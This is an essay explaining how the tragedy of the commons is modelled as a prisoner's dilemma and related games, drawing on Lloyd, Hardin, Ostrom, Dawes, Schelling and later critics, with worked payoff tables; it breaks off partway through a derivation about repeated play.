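# The tragedy of the commons as a prisoner's dilemma, and what changes when the players differ

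## Shared resources and the basic ideas of game theory

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each gain from taking more, even though they all lose if everyone does. Fisheries, forests, groundwater and the atmosphere are the standard examples. Economists, political scientists and biologists often model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game that dates from about 1950. The game is appealing largely because it fits into a table of four cells, but it relies on assumptions about the users that are easy to overlook, including, in its usual form, that they are all alike.

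### The pasture

Most accounts start with the example of a shared pasture, which goes back to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who published *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833. Lloyd compared an enclosed field with a common. If a field already feeds as many animals as it can, its owner gains nothing by adding another, because it eats feed that the owner's other animals need. On a common, the new animal takes feed from all the cattle there, so the owners share the loss in proportion to the number of cattle each has, and the one who added the animal bears only a small part of it. If ten herdsmen each keep five animals on a common with no grass to spare, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all of it but bears only about a tenth of the loss in feed.

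Lloyd wrote that a common has its own "point of saturation", past which a prudent owner stops adding stock, though this point differs from that of an enclosed field. His real subject was human population, and the choice he had in mind was whether to have another child.

The idea predates 1833. Aristotle wrote that what belongs to the greatest number gets the least care. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) quotes the passage among several early forerunners. In *The Banality of the Commons*, the legal historian Stuart Banner traces the argument back centuries and finds that writers on overpopulation were already using it in Lloyd's day.

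The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its name. In *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) argued that population growth has no "technical solution", meaning none that the natural sciences can supply without a change in human values. He used Lloyd's example of cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from its sale, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He gains overall, so he adds the animal, then another. Because every other herdsman reasons the same way, Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

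With *n* herdsmen who bear the damage equally, the owner's net gain from an extra animal is roughly 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 when there are ten of them. Hardin's figures need one correction, because if the total damage is exactly 1, the group's gain and loss nearly cancel, and the ruin is hard to explain. So let the total damage be *D*. The owner profits from the extra animal as long as *D*/*n* is below 1, while the group loses if *D* is above 1. The tragedy occurs when *D* is between 1 and *n*, a range that widens as the number of herdsmen grows.

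Hardin applied the same calculation in reverse to pollution. A factory owner bears only a share of the cost of the waste he discharges, so he will discharge it if that share is less than the cost of cleaning it first. Hardin also gave parking in Leominster, Massachusetts, as an example of a commons. The city covered its parking meters with bags over the Christmas season, which made scarce spaces free when demand was highest.

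### Common-pool resources, open access and common property

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep users out of and where what one user takes is gone for the others. Pastures, fisheries and parking lots are examples. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, gave the term its usual definition: a natural or man-made system large enough to make it costly, though not impossible, to exclude people from its benefits.

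Ostrom insisted on distinguishing a resource system from the units that people draw from it. A fishing ground, for example, is a stock, and the tons of fish landed each year are a flow. Many boats can work the same ground at once, but a fish landed by one boat is no longer available to the others. A renewable resource lasts if people, on average, take from it no faster than it refills.

The second feature, which economists call subtractability, distinguishes common-pool resources from public goods. It is also hard to keep people from using a weather forecast, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so nobody can overuse it. The first feature distinguishes common-pool resources from private goods. Margaret McKean's table of goods for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization lists fish as private goods and the fishery as a common-pool good. As Dietz and colleagues point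 out, it is hard to control who goes fishing but easy to control who gets a fish once someone has caught it. This matters for the herdsman's calculation because a harvester can sell the catch at its full price while the damage to the stock falls on everyone.

Both features can change. Barbed wire, for example, made it much cheaper to keep strangers off rangeland. Resources also differ in how they recover. Radio bandwidth is subtractable, since too many users on one band interfere with each other, but it is fully available again as soon as they stop. The ruin Hardin described requires a resource that overuse depletes, leaving less for later.

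None of this determines what rules apply to the resource. Under open access, there are no rules about who may use it or how much they may take. Under common property, a known group such as a village, a cooperative or an extended family holds the resource and can restrict its use. Governments and private owners can also hold common-pool resources. The resource economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wrote in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property", addressing a confusion that Hardin had done much to spread. His "pasture open to all" is an open-access pasture, and Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, list the conflation of open access with commons among his conceptual mistakes. Legal title is a poor guide to whether a resource is open access or common property. In a number of developing countries, the state took over forests and pastures that villages had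 managed, then had too few staff to watch them, so land that legally belonged to the government was in practice open to anyone.

In the 1950s, H. Scott Gordon and Milner Schaefer worked out what open access does to a fishery, in a model that Dietz and colleagues describe. As boats put in more effort, the catch that the stock can sustain rises to a maximum and then falls, because the depleted stock replaces itself more slowly. Costs rise in a straight line with effort. A single owner would stop where profit is highest, which comes before the maximum catch. Under open access the fleet goes past both points, because each fisher counts the cost of his own effort and ignores the cost it imposes on the others.

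### Players, strategies and payoffs

The fisher who ignores the others' costs is still affected by what the others do. Game theory studies choices that depend on one another in this way. A game has players, and each player has a set of strategies, or possible courses of action. A herdsman's strategies might be "add an animal" and "hold back". Every combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and each player's payoff measures how good that outcome is by that player's own standards. Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. A herdsman who wants more cattle to feed an orphanage also has payoffs, and can still end up in a tragedy of the commons.

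A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A game can have a Nash equilibrium even if no player has a dominant strategy. For example, a driver does best to keep left when everyone else keeps left, and to keep right when everyone else keeps right. Both arrangements are equilibria, but neither side of the road is dominant, because the best choice depends on what the other drivers do. If every player has a strictly dominant strategy, the only equilibrium is the one in which they all play their dominant strategies. An equilibrium can be an outcome that every player dislikes, even though none of them would gain by changing only their own choice.

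### The prisoner's dilemma

That is what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge.

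Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing is defecting. In each cell of the table, the first payoff is Tanya's and the second is Cinque's.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Tanya defects** | T, S | P, P |

T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

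T > R > P > S.

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets R by staying silent and T by confessing, and T is larger. If he confesses, she gets S by staying silent and P by confessing, and P is larger. Confessing, or defecting, is therefore her dominant strategy, and by the same reasoning it is his. Both confess and receive P, although both would have preferred R. Mutual confession is an equilibrium because whoever switched alone would drop from P to S, but mutual silence is not, because either could gain by confessing.

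For the argument to hold, Tanya needs to know only her own payoffs, not whether Cinque is rational or what he wants. It depends only on the order of the four payoffs, not on the size of the gaps between them.

The same entry gives a version without a crime. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 2. If they swap, each ends with 2. If both keep their caps, each ends with 1. If only one hands over a cap, that player ends with 0 and the other with 3. So T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and by the argument above no exchange takes place.

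Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Flood and Dresher thought the game cast doubt on Nash's equilibria as the natural "solutions" of games. Nash replied that behaviour over a long series of rounds does not show what is rational in a single round, because in a series a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners soon afterwards, for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

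### Games without reasoning

Biologists use the same table for bacteria that feed on the same sugar, even though bacteria, unlike Bill and Rose, don't think before they act. In evolutionary game theory, an individual has a strategy, usually inherited, rather than choosing one. Payoffs stand for reproductive success, so a strategy with a higher payoff than the others makes up a larger share of the next generation. In the replicator equation, which expresses this mathematically, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. The same equation can also describe people who copy whoever is doing well.

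If a large population of cap-swappers meets in random pairs, and some always give while others always keep, a keeper gets exactly 1 more than a giver would with the same partner. Keepers therefore leave more offspring in every generation, and givers dwindle towards nothing. Defection wins, as it did for the prisoners in their cells, but here no one has to reason about what to do. If *x* is the fraction of givers, the average payoff is 1 + *x*, so it falls from 2 towards 1 as the keepers take over.

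Later in the same essay, Hardin made an argument of this kind against the hope that appeals to conscience could limit population. "People vary", he wrote. Some will respond to the appeal and have fewer children than those who ignore it. The people who ignore it will therefore supply a larger part of the next generation, and he argued that this would eventually eliminate conscience from the population. The argument depends on people differing, because selection could not favor one group over another if everyone had the same conscience.

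### The average herdsman

Hardin's herdsmen, though, all gain the same from an extra animal and bear the same share of the damage, so he could work out the gain and loss for one of them and apply the result to all. Real users are rarely so alike. Ostrom contrasts fishers from nearby villages, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish run out.

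The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that the prisoner's dilemma survives even if Tanya's payoffs are quite unlike Cinque's, provided that each of them ranks the four outcomes in the order above. Differences in herd size, however, can change what the players do. Suppose that nine of the ten herdsmen own four animals each and the tenth owns fourteen, so that there are still fifty cattle and the average herd is still five. By Lloyd's rule, the damage falls on owners in proportion to their stock, so the large owner bears 28 percent of it and each small owner 8 percent. Suppose also that an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 5 in all. A herdsman with the average herd would lose 0.5 from the damage and add the animal. Each small owner would lose 0.4 and also add one, but the large owner would lose 1.4 and would not. A calculation based on the average herd therefore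 uses the correct number of cattle but wrongly predicts that the largest owner will add an animal.

In an evolving population, the mix of users can also change while the pasture is in use. Kareva, Morin and Karev (2018), in *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers and encouragement*, built a model in which individuals consume at different rates, because this variation lets heavy consumers appear, prosper for a time and eventually harm the whole population. They noted that game theorists had long studied the trade-off between personal and collective good, but that many of the potentially relevant results were for "largely homogeneous populations of players". Whether those results carry over to mixed populations depends on when the average user represents the group well enough.

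## How overuse becomes a prisoner's dilemma

In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes two herders sharing a meadow where up to *L* animals can graze for a season and be well fed at the end. A herder cooperates by grazing *L*/2 animals and defects by grazing as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit, which Ostrom assumes is more than *L*/2. In each cell, the first number is the first herder's profit.

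| | Second herder grazes *L*/2 | Second herder grazes more |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder grazes *L*/2** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **First herder grazes more** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

So T is 11, R is 10, P is 0 and S is −1, which is the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. If the neighbour keeps to *L*/2, overgrazing earns 11 instead of 10. If the neighbour overgrazes, doing the same earns 0 instead of −1. Overgrazing is therefore dominant, and two herders who cannot make a binding contract both end up with nothing when they could have had 10 each.

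Ostrom chose profits of 11, 10, 0 and −1 to illustrate the dilemma. A real pasture could have different profits, which could produce a different game. She credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with the idea of writing Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma. Dawes had worked out payoffs from the two things Hardin described, a gain that goes to one person and a loss that everyone shares.

### Dawes's game for any number of players

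Most commons have more than two users, so the payoff table has to cover more players. The simplest extension would pay every cooperator S and every defector T whenever a group contains some of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma expresses doubt that many real situations look like this. Under this rule, one overgrazer among a hundred herders would hurt the others as badly as fifty would.

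Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, instead let the harm from each player's overuse add up. One of his examples was a motorist deciding whether to buy an anti-pollution device. Going without it saves the motorist money, but everyone in town breathes the exhaust. In the game, each of *n* players cooperates or defects. A cooperator receives *c*. A defector receives *c* + *d*, where *d* is the private gain from overuse. Each defection also causes a loss of *d* + 1, which all *n* players, defectors included, share equally. The 1 is the amount by which the group's loss exceeds the defector's gain, and it is the unit for measuring *c* and *d*. Without that excess, a defection would only move wealth from some players to another.

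Suppose that *m* of the other players defect. A player who cooperates pays a share of *m* penalties and ends with

*c* − *m*(*d* + 1)/*n*.

A player who defects gains *d* but adds one more penalty, and ends with

*c* + *d* − (*m* + 1)(*d* + 1)/*n*.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of defecting:

*d* − (*d* + 1)/*n* = [(*n* − 1)*d* − 1]/*n*.

This is positive whenever *d* is greater than 1/(*n* − 1). Because *m* has dropped out, a player doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Their defections reduce the player's payoff by the same amount whichever choice the player makes. But if everyone defects, each player receives *c* + *d*, loses *d* + 1 in penalties and is left with *c* − 1, which is less than the *c* each would have if everyone cooperated.

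The condition on *d* matches the range worked out earlier for Hardin's pasture, where an extra animal worth 1 to its owner brings tragedy if its total damage is between 1 and *n*. In Dawes's game, the damage is (*d* + 1)/*d* times the private gain. This ratio is always above 1 and is below *n* exactly when *d* is greater than 1/(*n* − 1).

With two players the condition becomes *d* > 1, and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom's herders fit it exactly if each earns 10 when both cooperate, overgrazing brings in an extra 12, and each herder who overgrazes causes a loss of 22, which the two share equally. A lone overgrazer earns 10 + 12 − 11 = 11, and the other herder earns 10 − 11 = −1. If both overgraze, each earns 10 + 12 − 22 = 0.

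Dawes noted that not every two-person prisoner's dilemma fits his version, the commons dilemma game, in which defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other player does. For example, in the bank robber version he quotes, a prisoner goes free by confessing alone, serves one year if both stay silent, five if both confess, and ten if only the partner confesses. Confessing therefore saves one year if the partner stays silent but five if the partner confesses.

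Dawes illustrated the game with ten players. Each receives $20 for cooperating or $120 for defecting, but each defection also brings a $120 penalty, which is split equally among all ten players at $12 each.

| Others who defect | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $108 |
| 1 | $8 | $96 |
| 5 | −$40 | $48 |
| 9 | −$88 | $0 |

Defecting pays a player $88 more than cooperating in every row, yet all ten players get nothing if they all defect, compared with $20 each if they all cooperate. The $88 is the extra $100 minus the defector's own $12 share of the penalty. Within any mixed group, defectors get $100 more than cooperators, but dominance depends on the $88 difference between two choices open to the same person, not the $100 difference between two people. Dawes (1974) warned in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making* that readers sometimes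 confuse the two comparisons.

The advantage of defecting grows with the size of the group because more people split the penalty. On the same terms, defecting is worth $40 more than cooperating in a pair, $88 more in a group of ten and $98.80 more in a group of a hundred. A person playing alone would lose $20 by defecting because, like the owner of Lloyd's enclosed field, they would bear the whole penalty.

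Dawes saw this effect of size in an experiment by Marwell and Schmitt, whose players defected more often in groups of three than in pairs. That evidence is weak because, as Dawes acknowledges in a footnote, the payoffs for the pairs were not the ones his game would give. In the experiment, defecting was worth 2 more than cooperating in the pairs, and also 2 more in the groups of three if one averages a player's results against the two opponents, as Dawes did. Something other than a larger incentive may therefore explain why the groups of three defected more.

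Dawes designed the game so that psychologists could run it for real money. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes 1980) describes an experiment he ran with McTavish and Shaklee, in which people in groups of eight each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each person would earn $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, but defecting paid $8 more than cooperating whatever the others did. In groups that could not talk beforehand, 31 percent cooperated, compared with 72 percent in groups that could. The proof therefore predicts behavior poorly even when the cash payoffs meet its conditions. Dawes attributes this to people also caring about other players' earnings, norms and their own conscience. Someone who cares about these more than the extra $8 is not in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the money alone would create one.

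### What Hamburger and Schelling added

In the same year as Dawes's game, Henry Hamburger showed how the many-person game is related to the two-person one. His argument, as Dawes gives it, uses a graph with one line for what a cooperator earns and another for what a defector earns, each plotted against the number of cooperators. Hamburger proved that if both lines are straight and the game is a dilemma, it is equivalent to one in which every player plays a two-person prisoner's dilemma against each of the others at once, making a single choice for all of these games and adding up the results. The two lines are parallel when defecting gains a player the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. Dawes then proved that the games with parallel lines are exactly his commons dilemma games.

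A three-player game with poker chips, also from Dawes, makes this easier to see. A blue chip earns its player $1. A red chip earns its player $3 but costs each of the three players $1. Whatever the others play, red pays $1 more than blue, yet all three players earn nothing if they all play red and $1 each if they all play blue. The payoffs are the same if each player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, where T is $1, R is 50 cents, P is zero and S is −50 cents. A lone red player collects $1 from each game, or $2 in all. Each blue player gains 50 cents against the other blue, loses 50 cents against the red and finishes with nothing.

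Hamburger's result shows that if the damage adds up evenly, a commons with ten users has the same payoffs as forty-five two-person dilemmas, so the two-herder table is more than an analogy. But the payoffs in those small games depend on the total number of users in the commons, so payoffs measured for two isolated users wouldn't apply unchanged to a village. Dawes also pointed to differences beyond the arithmetic. In a pair, all the harm falls on one other person, who knows who caused it and can retaliate if the two play again. In a large group, the harm is spread thin, the defector may stay anonymous, and a player who retaliates by defecting hurts everyone.

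The economist Thomas Schelling started from the general case. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices like that of the hockey players who went bareheaded because the others did, though they would have accepted a rule requiring helmets. He set four conditions for a prisoner's dilemma with many identical players:

1. All of them have the same two choices and the same payoffs.
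2. One choice is dominant, and it is the same one for everybody.
3. Whatever a player does, that player is better off the more of the others cooperate.
4. There is some number *k*, greater than 1, such that *k* or more cooperators do better than if everyone had defected, even when nobody joins them. Fewer than *k* do not.

These conditions allow curved lines as well as straight ones, so they cover more games than Dawes's. Their main addition is *k*, the size of the smallest coalition worth joining. In the dollar game, eight cooperators would each lose $4, because the two defectors would together cost each of them $24. Nine would each keep $8, so *k* is 9, and the lone defector would make $108. In Dawes's game in general, *k* is the first whole number above *nd*/(*d* + 1), so it grows in proportion to group size. On the same dollar terms, a hundred players would need 84 cooperators.

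Schelling showed that *k* can behave quite differently in other situations. If shipowners want a lighthouse, the number needed to make it worthwhile depends on its cost, not on how many others use it without paying. When whalers agree to limit their catch, the number who stay outside the agreement matters more, because enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for any number of others. The temptation to defect can also change as cooperation spreads. When more whalers hold back, more whales are left for one who does not. Schelling reserved the heading "The Commons" for a different kind of game, in which each user picks one of two pastures.

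### Taking too much and giving too little

Similar arithmetic applies when people fail to pay for something they all want. Vilfredo Pareto had described the logic by 1935 for a harmful act that each person profits from committing, even though all would like everyone to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that his argument works equally well for contributions. The first formal link to the prisoner's dilemma came from work on contributions. Two years before Dawes's game appeared, Russell Hardin's *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma* (1971) showed that a group trying to supply itself with a collective good can face a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Hardin built on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why people with a common interest often fail to act on it.

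In the public goods game, each player has an endowment *E* and either gives it up or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies whatever the players give by a factor *r* and divides the result equally among all *n*. A player who keeps *E* gains *E* but shrinks the pot by *rE*, a loss that everyone shares. This is Dawes's game with *E* as the private gain and *rE* as the damage. It is a dilemma if *r* is greater than 1, so that each refusal hurts the group, and less than *n*, so that the refuser's share of the loss is smaller than *E*. If ten people have $10 each and *r* is 3, a contributor gets back only $3 of his $10. Each player ends with $30 if everyone gives, but only $10 if nobody does.

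Joining a union can have the same form. In a model by David Messick that Dawes analysed, the chance that a union wins its demands equals the fraction of workers who join, and all the workers benefit if it wins. Suppose there are a hundred workers, dues are $20 and success is worth $1,000 to each worker. One more member raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth $10 to that member, less than the dues. So nobody joins, though each would gain $980 if all did. Dawes proved that, for players who care only about their expected earnings, Messick's game is a dilemma exactly when it is a commons dilemma game.

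Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer questioned whether such dilemmas always get worse in larger groups. They argued that the chance of falling exactly one contribution short need not depend on the group's size. Dawes thought it usually does depend on size, since a candidate for city council is more likely to lose by three votes than a candidate for governor is. His answer is plausible for elections, but it relies on an assumption about probabilities that the original game does not need.

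Dawes later called the two kinds of problem "take some" games, such as the chip game, and "give some" games. In his give-some game, each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Keeping always pays a player $8 more than giving, but each player gets $12 if everyone gives and only $8 if everyone keeps. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, accept the prisoner's dilemma as a model of both problems but object that it makes them look like mirror images. The two problems differ in rivalry, also called subtractability, which fish have and weather forecasts lack. The payoffs don't show this difference, because *d* can be either the value of something taken or the cost of something not given.

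### What the proof assumes

Dawes's proof that overuse is dominant and leaves everyone worse off relies on five assumptions:

- Each player has two choices. Ostrom's herders either keep to *L*/2 or overgraze, although a real herder could add one animal or twenty.

- All players gain the same amount, *d*, from defecting. That is why a single calculation works for the whole group. The average player's incentive is also everyone else's.

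- All players bear equal shares of the damage, including those who hold back. Dawes recognised that some polluting industries profit so much and pay so little of the price that they might prefer universal defection. Even cooperators may escape the damage, since, as Bovens (2015), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Voting Game*, observes, a herdsman who feeds his animal in a barn may lose nothing when the pasture deteriorates.

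- Every defection does the same damage, whether it is the first or the last. Otherwise *m* would not drop out of the formula, and a player's best choice could depend on how many others defect. In the case of public goods, Brennan and Brooks argue that each further contribution is usually worth less than the one before. The temptation to defect then rises with the number of cooperators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

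- The players choose once, under rules they cannot change. If they meet repeatedly, defecting may no longer be dominant, for the reason that Nash gave Flood and Dresher. Ostrom's objection was to the fixed rules. The prisoners cannot alter the prosecutor's offer, she wrote, but people who share a pasture or a fishery can often agree on new rules for using it.

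## Shared resources that are not prisoner's dilemmas

In Dawes's formal game, every defection does the same damage, so the tenth herdsman has as much reason to overgraze as the first. On a pasture where each extra animal does more harm than the one before, the incentive to overgraze can shrink until some herdsmen do better by holding back, even if all of them are alike.

### Must freedom in a commons bring ruin?

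In *The Control of Resources* (1982), the economist Partha Dasgupta quoted Hardin's passage about the herdsmen and remarked that few passages so short and so famous contained "as many errors". Runge (1984) takes up the criticism in *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics*. Hardin ignored the cost of buying and keeping an animal, which limits the size of each herdsman's herd, and nobody can predict the extent of overgrazing without knowing that cost. Dasgupta agreed that the herdsmen would keep too many animals, but a herd can be too large for the group's good without destroying the pasture.

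Dasgupta (2005) writes in *Common Property Resources* that an open-access resource escapes ruin only if the cost of extracting it is high relative to its value. Tropical rainforests were safe until the chainsaw arrived, and ocean fisheries were safe until boats could track schools of fish and trawl the sea bottom. This protection can come late, as it did for whales. Taylor (1987) recounts in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* that whalers in the 1950s and 1960s knowingly killed blue and fin whales much faster than the whales could breed. Profits fell as the whales became scarce, and by 1968 only Japan and the USSR were still in the industry. Taylor thinks it fairly certain that the blue whale would otherwise have been hunted to extinction.

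Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, tries to turn Hardin's passage into a payoff table. If every herdsman keeps one cow, each gets 1. If one herdsman alone adds a second cow, he gets just under 2 and the others get just under 1. If everyone adds a cow, everyone gets 0, the ruin that Hardin predicted. But universal defection is not a Nash equilibrium in this table, because a herdsman who kept to one cow while the others added theirs would get more than 0. The herdsmen's problem is to settle who keeps only one cow. Diekert compares this to the problem of two friends who want to attend a concert together, although one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

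Diekert acknowledges that Hardin had something else in mind. The table also assumes that all the other herdsmen act together, so it cannot show the point at which adding a cow stops being worthwhile. That point appears only if the herdsmen decide one at a time.

### Ten bulls

In the same paper as his formal game, Dawes had given an example where this is possible. Ten owners each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a common that can just support them. If one owner adds a bull, the weight of every bull falls to 900 pounds. That owner now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the total falls by 100 pounds to 9,900. Dawes calculated only the effect of this first extra bull, then concluded that if everyone added one, everyone would end up with nothing.

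Suppose that each further bull also takes 100 pounds off every animal. This is an assumption, but it fits both of Dawes's statements, since ten extra bulls would bring the weight to exactly zero. If *m* of the other owners have added a bull, an owner who holds back has one bull weighing 1,000 − 100*m* pounds. An owner who adds one has two bulls, each 100 pounds lighter than that. The gain from adding is

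2(900 − 100*m*) − (1,000 − 100*m*) = 800 − 100*m*.

| Others who have added a bull | Pounds if the owner holds back | Pounds if the owner adds a bull | Gain from adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 7 | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The gain shrinks because each new bull weighs less on arrival than the one before it did. Adding a bull is not a dominant strategy, since an owner is indifferent when eight others have added one and loses when nine have. Play therefore stops at eight or nine extra bulls. Eight extra bulls leave 3,600 pounds of cattle on the pasture and nine leave 1,900, compared with 10,000 at the start. With eight, the owners who added a bull have 400 pounds each and the two who held back have 200. All ten are far worse off than when they began, even though the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

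The straight-line assumption determines where play stops, but no other assumption that leaves all ten owners with nothing would make adding a bull strictly dominant either. A bull cannot weigh less than zero, so the last owner to add one would have done at least as well by holding back. Dawes's dollar game avoids this difficulty because a lone cooperator can end up with a negative payoff.

### Chicken and assurance

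The bull owners are playing a version of Chicken, a game named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) shows that swapping the two lowest payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma produces Chicken, and swapping the two highest produces the assurance game, also known as the Stag Hunt.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
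|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate |
| Assurance | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect |

Chicken suits a resource that can survive some overuse but not overuse by everyone. Taylor and Ward made this case in 1982, arguing that lakes, rivers and fisheries keep much of their value up to a critical level of use, beyond which that value "falls catastrophically" (quoted in Hovi, *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, 1986). For example, two fleets might share a lake that can withstand overfishing by one of them but not by both. Each fleet earns 3 if both hold back. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns 2. If both overfish, the stock collapses and both earn 0. A fleet therefore does better to hold back if its rival overfishes. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each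 of them one fleet overfishes while the other holds back.

Hovi explains that in a larger group, holding back leaves a user better off only while fewer than some critical number of others do so. The theory can predict roughly how many users will hold back, but not which ones. On the bull pasture, one or two of the ten owners will hold back.

In *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026) show how a renewable stock can produce a game of Chicken. In their model, users are more likely to start overharvesting when the resource is plentiful and more likely to stop when it is scarce. A very large population settles into a mix of overharvesters and cooperators, with the stock at half the level that full cooperation would sustain. The resource's survival depends on the assumption that users respond to scarcity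 in time. If they all kept overharvesting, it would disappear.

The assurance game describes a resource that recovers only if everyone leaves it alone. Suppose each of two crews can fish a spawning ground now for a catch worth 1. If both stay away, the stock recovers and is worth 3 to each. If only one stays away, the stock does not recover and that crew gets nothing. Each crew will stay away if it trusts the other to do the same. Both crews fishing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying away, which both crews prefer.

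Runge (1981), in *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*, argued that common grazing is often a problem of this kind, using traditional grazing in Botswana as the main case. Runge's 1984 paper supported the argument with a model of identical users. Each benefits from his own output but suffers damage that depends on everyone's output. He raises his output until the benefit of one more unit equals the extra damage to himself, but the group would do best if each user counted the damage to everyone. Runge pointed out that a user's best output depends on what the others produce, so no choice is dominant. This holds if the damage from each further unit changes as total output rises. If every unit did the same damage, as in Dawes's formal game, each user would have a dominant strategy.

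Runge also argued that users who could count on one another to keep to the best level would have no reason to overproduce, but this does not follow from the model. At the best level for the group, a user still gains more from one more unit than he loses from his own share of the damage, so he would benefit from breaking the agreement even if he were certain that the others would keep it. To make restraint an equilibrium, Runge has to assume that villagers keep their promises, which Dasgupta calls "a pleasant assumption, not much more". They may do so only because they fear punishment. Dasgupta adds that Runge's version does not seem to explain why cooperation over so many commons has broken down in recent decades.

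### Herders who can talk

Cole and Grossman (2010), in *Institutions matter! Why the Herder Problem is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also favour the assurance game, but for a different reason. The police keep the two prisoners apart, whereas herders can talk and make arrangements that change their expected payoffs. Cole and Grossman conclude that overgrazing would not always be the dominant strategy in a properly modelled pasture. They do not claim that communication guarantees restraint, and Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2014), in *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture*, note that the outcome may still resemble that of a prisoner's dilemma, depending on such things as trust and communication.

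But talking does not by itself change the payoffs. If Tanya and Cinque had promised each other to stay silent, each would still get a shorter sentence by confessing. The proof therefore does not depend on the prisoners being in separate cells. Taylor makes the same point about commons, arguing that without the state or some other coercion, people have no more incentive to keep an agreement to hold back than they had to hold back before making it. The International Whaling Commission gave the whaling countries a place to talk, but it had no enforcement power, and its members often failed to agree on the quotas that biologists recommended.

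Talking can matter if it changes how people feel about the outcomes. One of Ostrom's herders earns 11 by overgrazing alone and 10 if both hold back. Suppose the two shake hands on a limit, and cheating a neighbour who kept his word causes shame equivalent to a loss of 2. Overgrazing alone is then worth only 9. The other payoffs stay the same, so the herders are now in an assurance game. The analysis of the original game still holds, because the handshake changed the payoffs. Shame equivalent to a loss of less than 1 would leave overgrazing dominant.

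Cole and Grossman's argument is stronger as a description of how people behave. In the experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, discussion more than doubled cooperation even though the cash payoffs stayed the same. A model of a village that leaves out conversation is therefore likely to predict more overgrazing than would occur.

Cole and colleagues argue that even Hardin's pasture depends on rules. Herders own their cattle and can sell them, and they own whatever grass their cattle eat. Without secure ownership, herders would have little reason to graze their cattle where others might claim them. They accept that enough subsistence herders could still exhaust the grass, but consider this much less likely. In their view, the payoffs that make overgrazing attractive come partly from rules that people could change.

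### The same pasture every year

Restraint can also become an equilibrium with the same yearly payoffs if the herders expect to share the pasture for many years. In a strategy called grim trigger, a herder holds back until someone overgrazes, then overgrazes every year after that.

Suppose everyone else is using grim trigger. A herder who overgrazes gains T − R this year but loses R − P in every later year. Let *r* be his discount rate, so that a payoff of 1 next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) to him now. The later losses are together worth (R − P)/*r* today, so he does better to hold back if

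*r* < (R − P)/(T − R).

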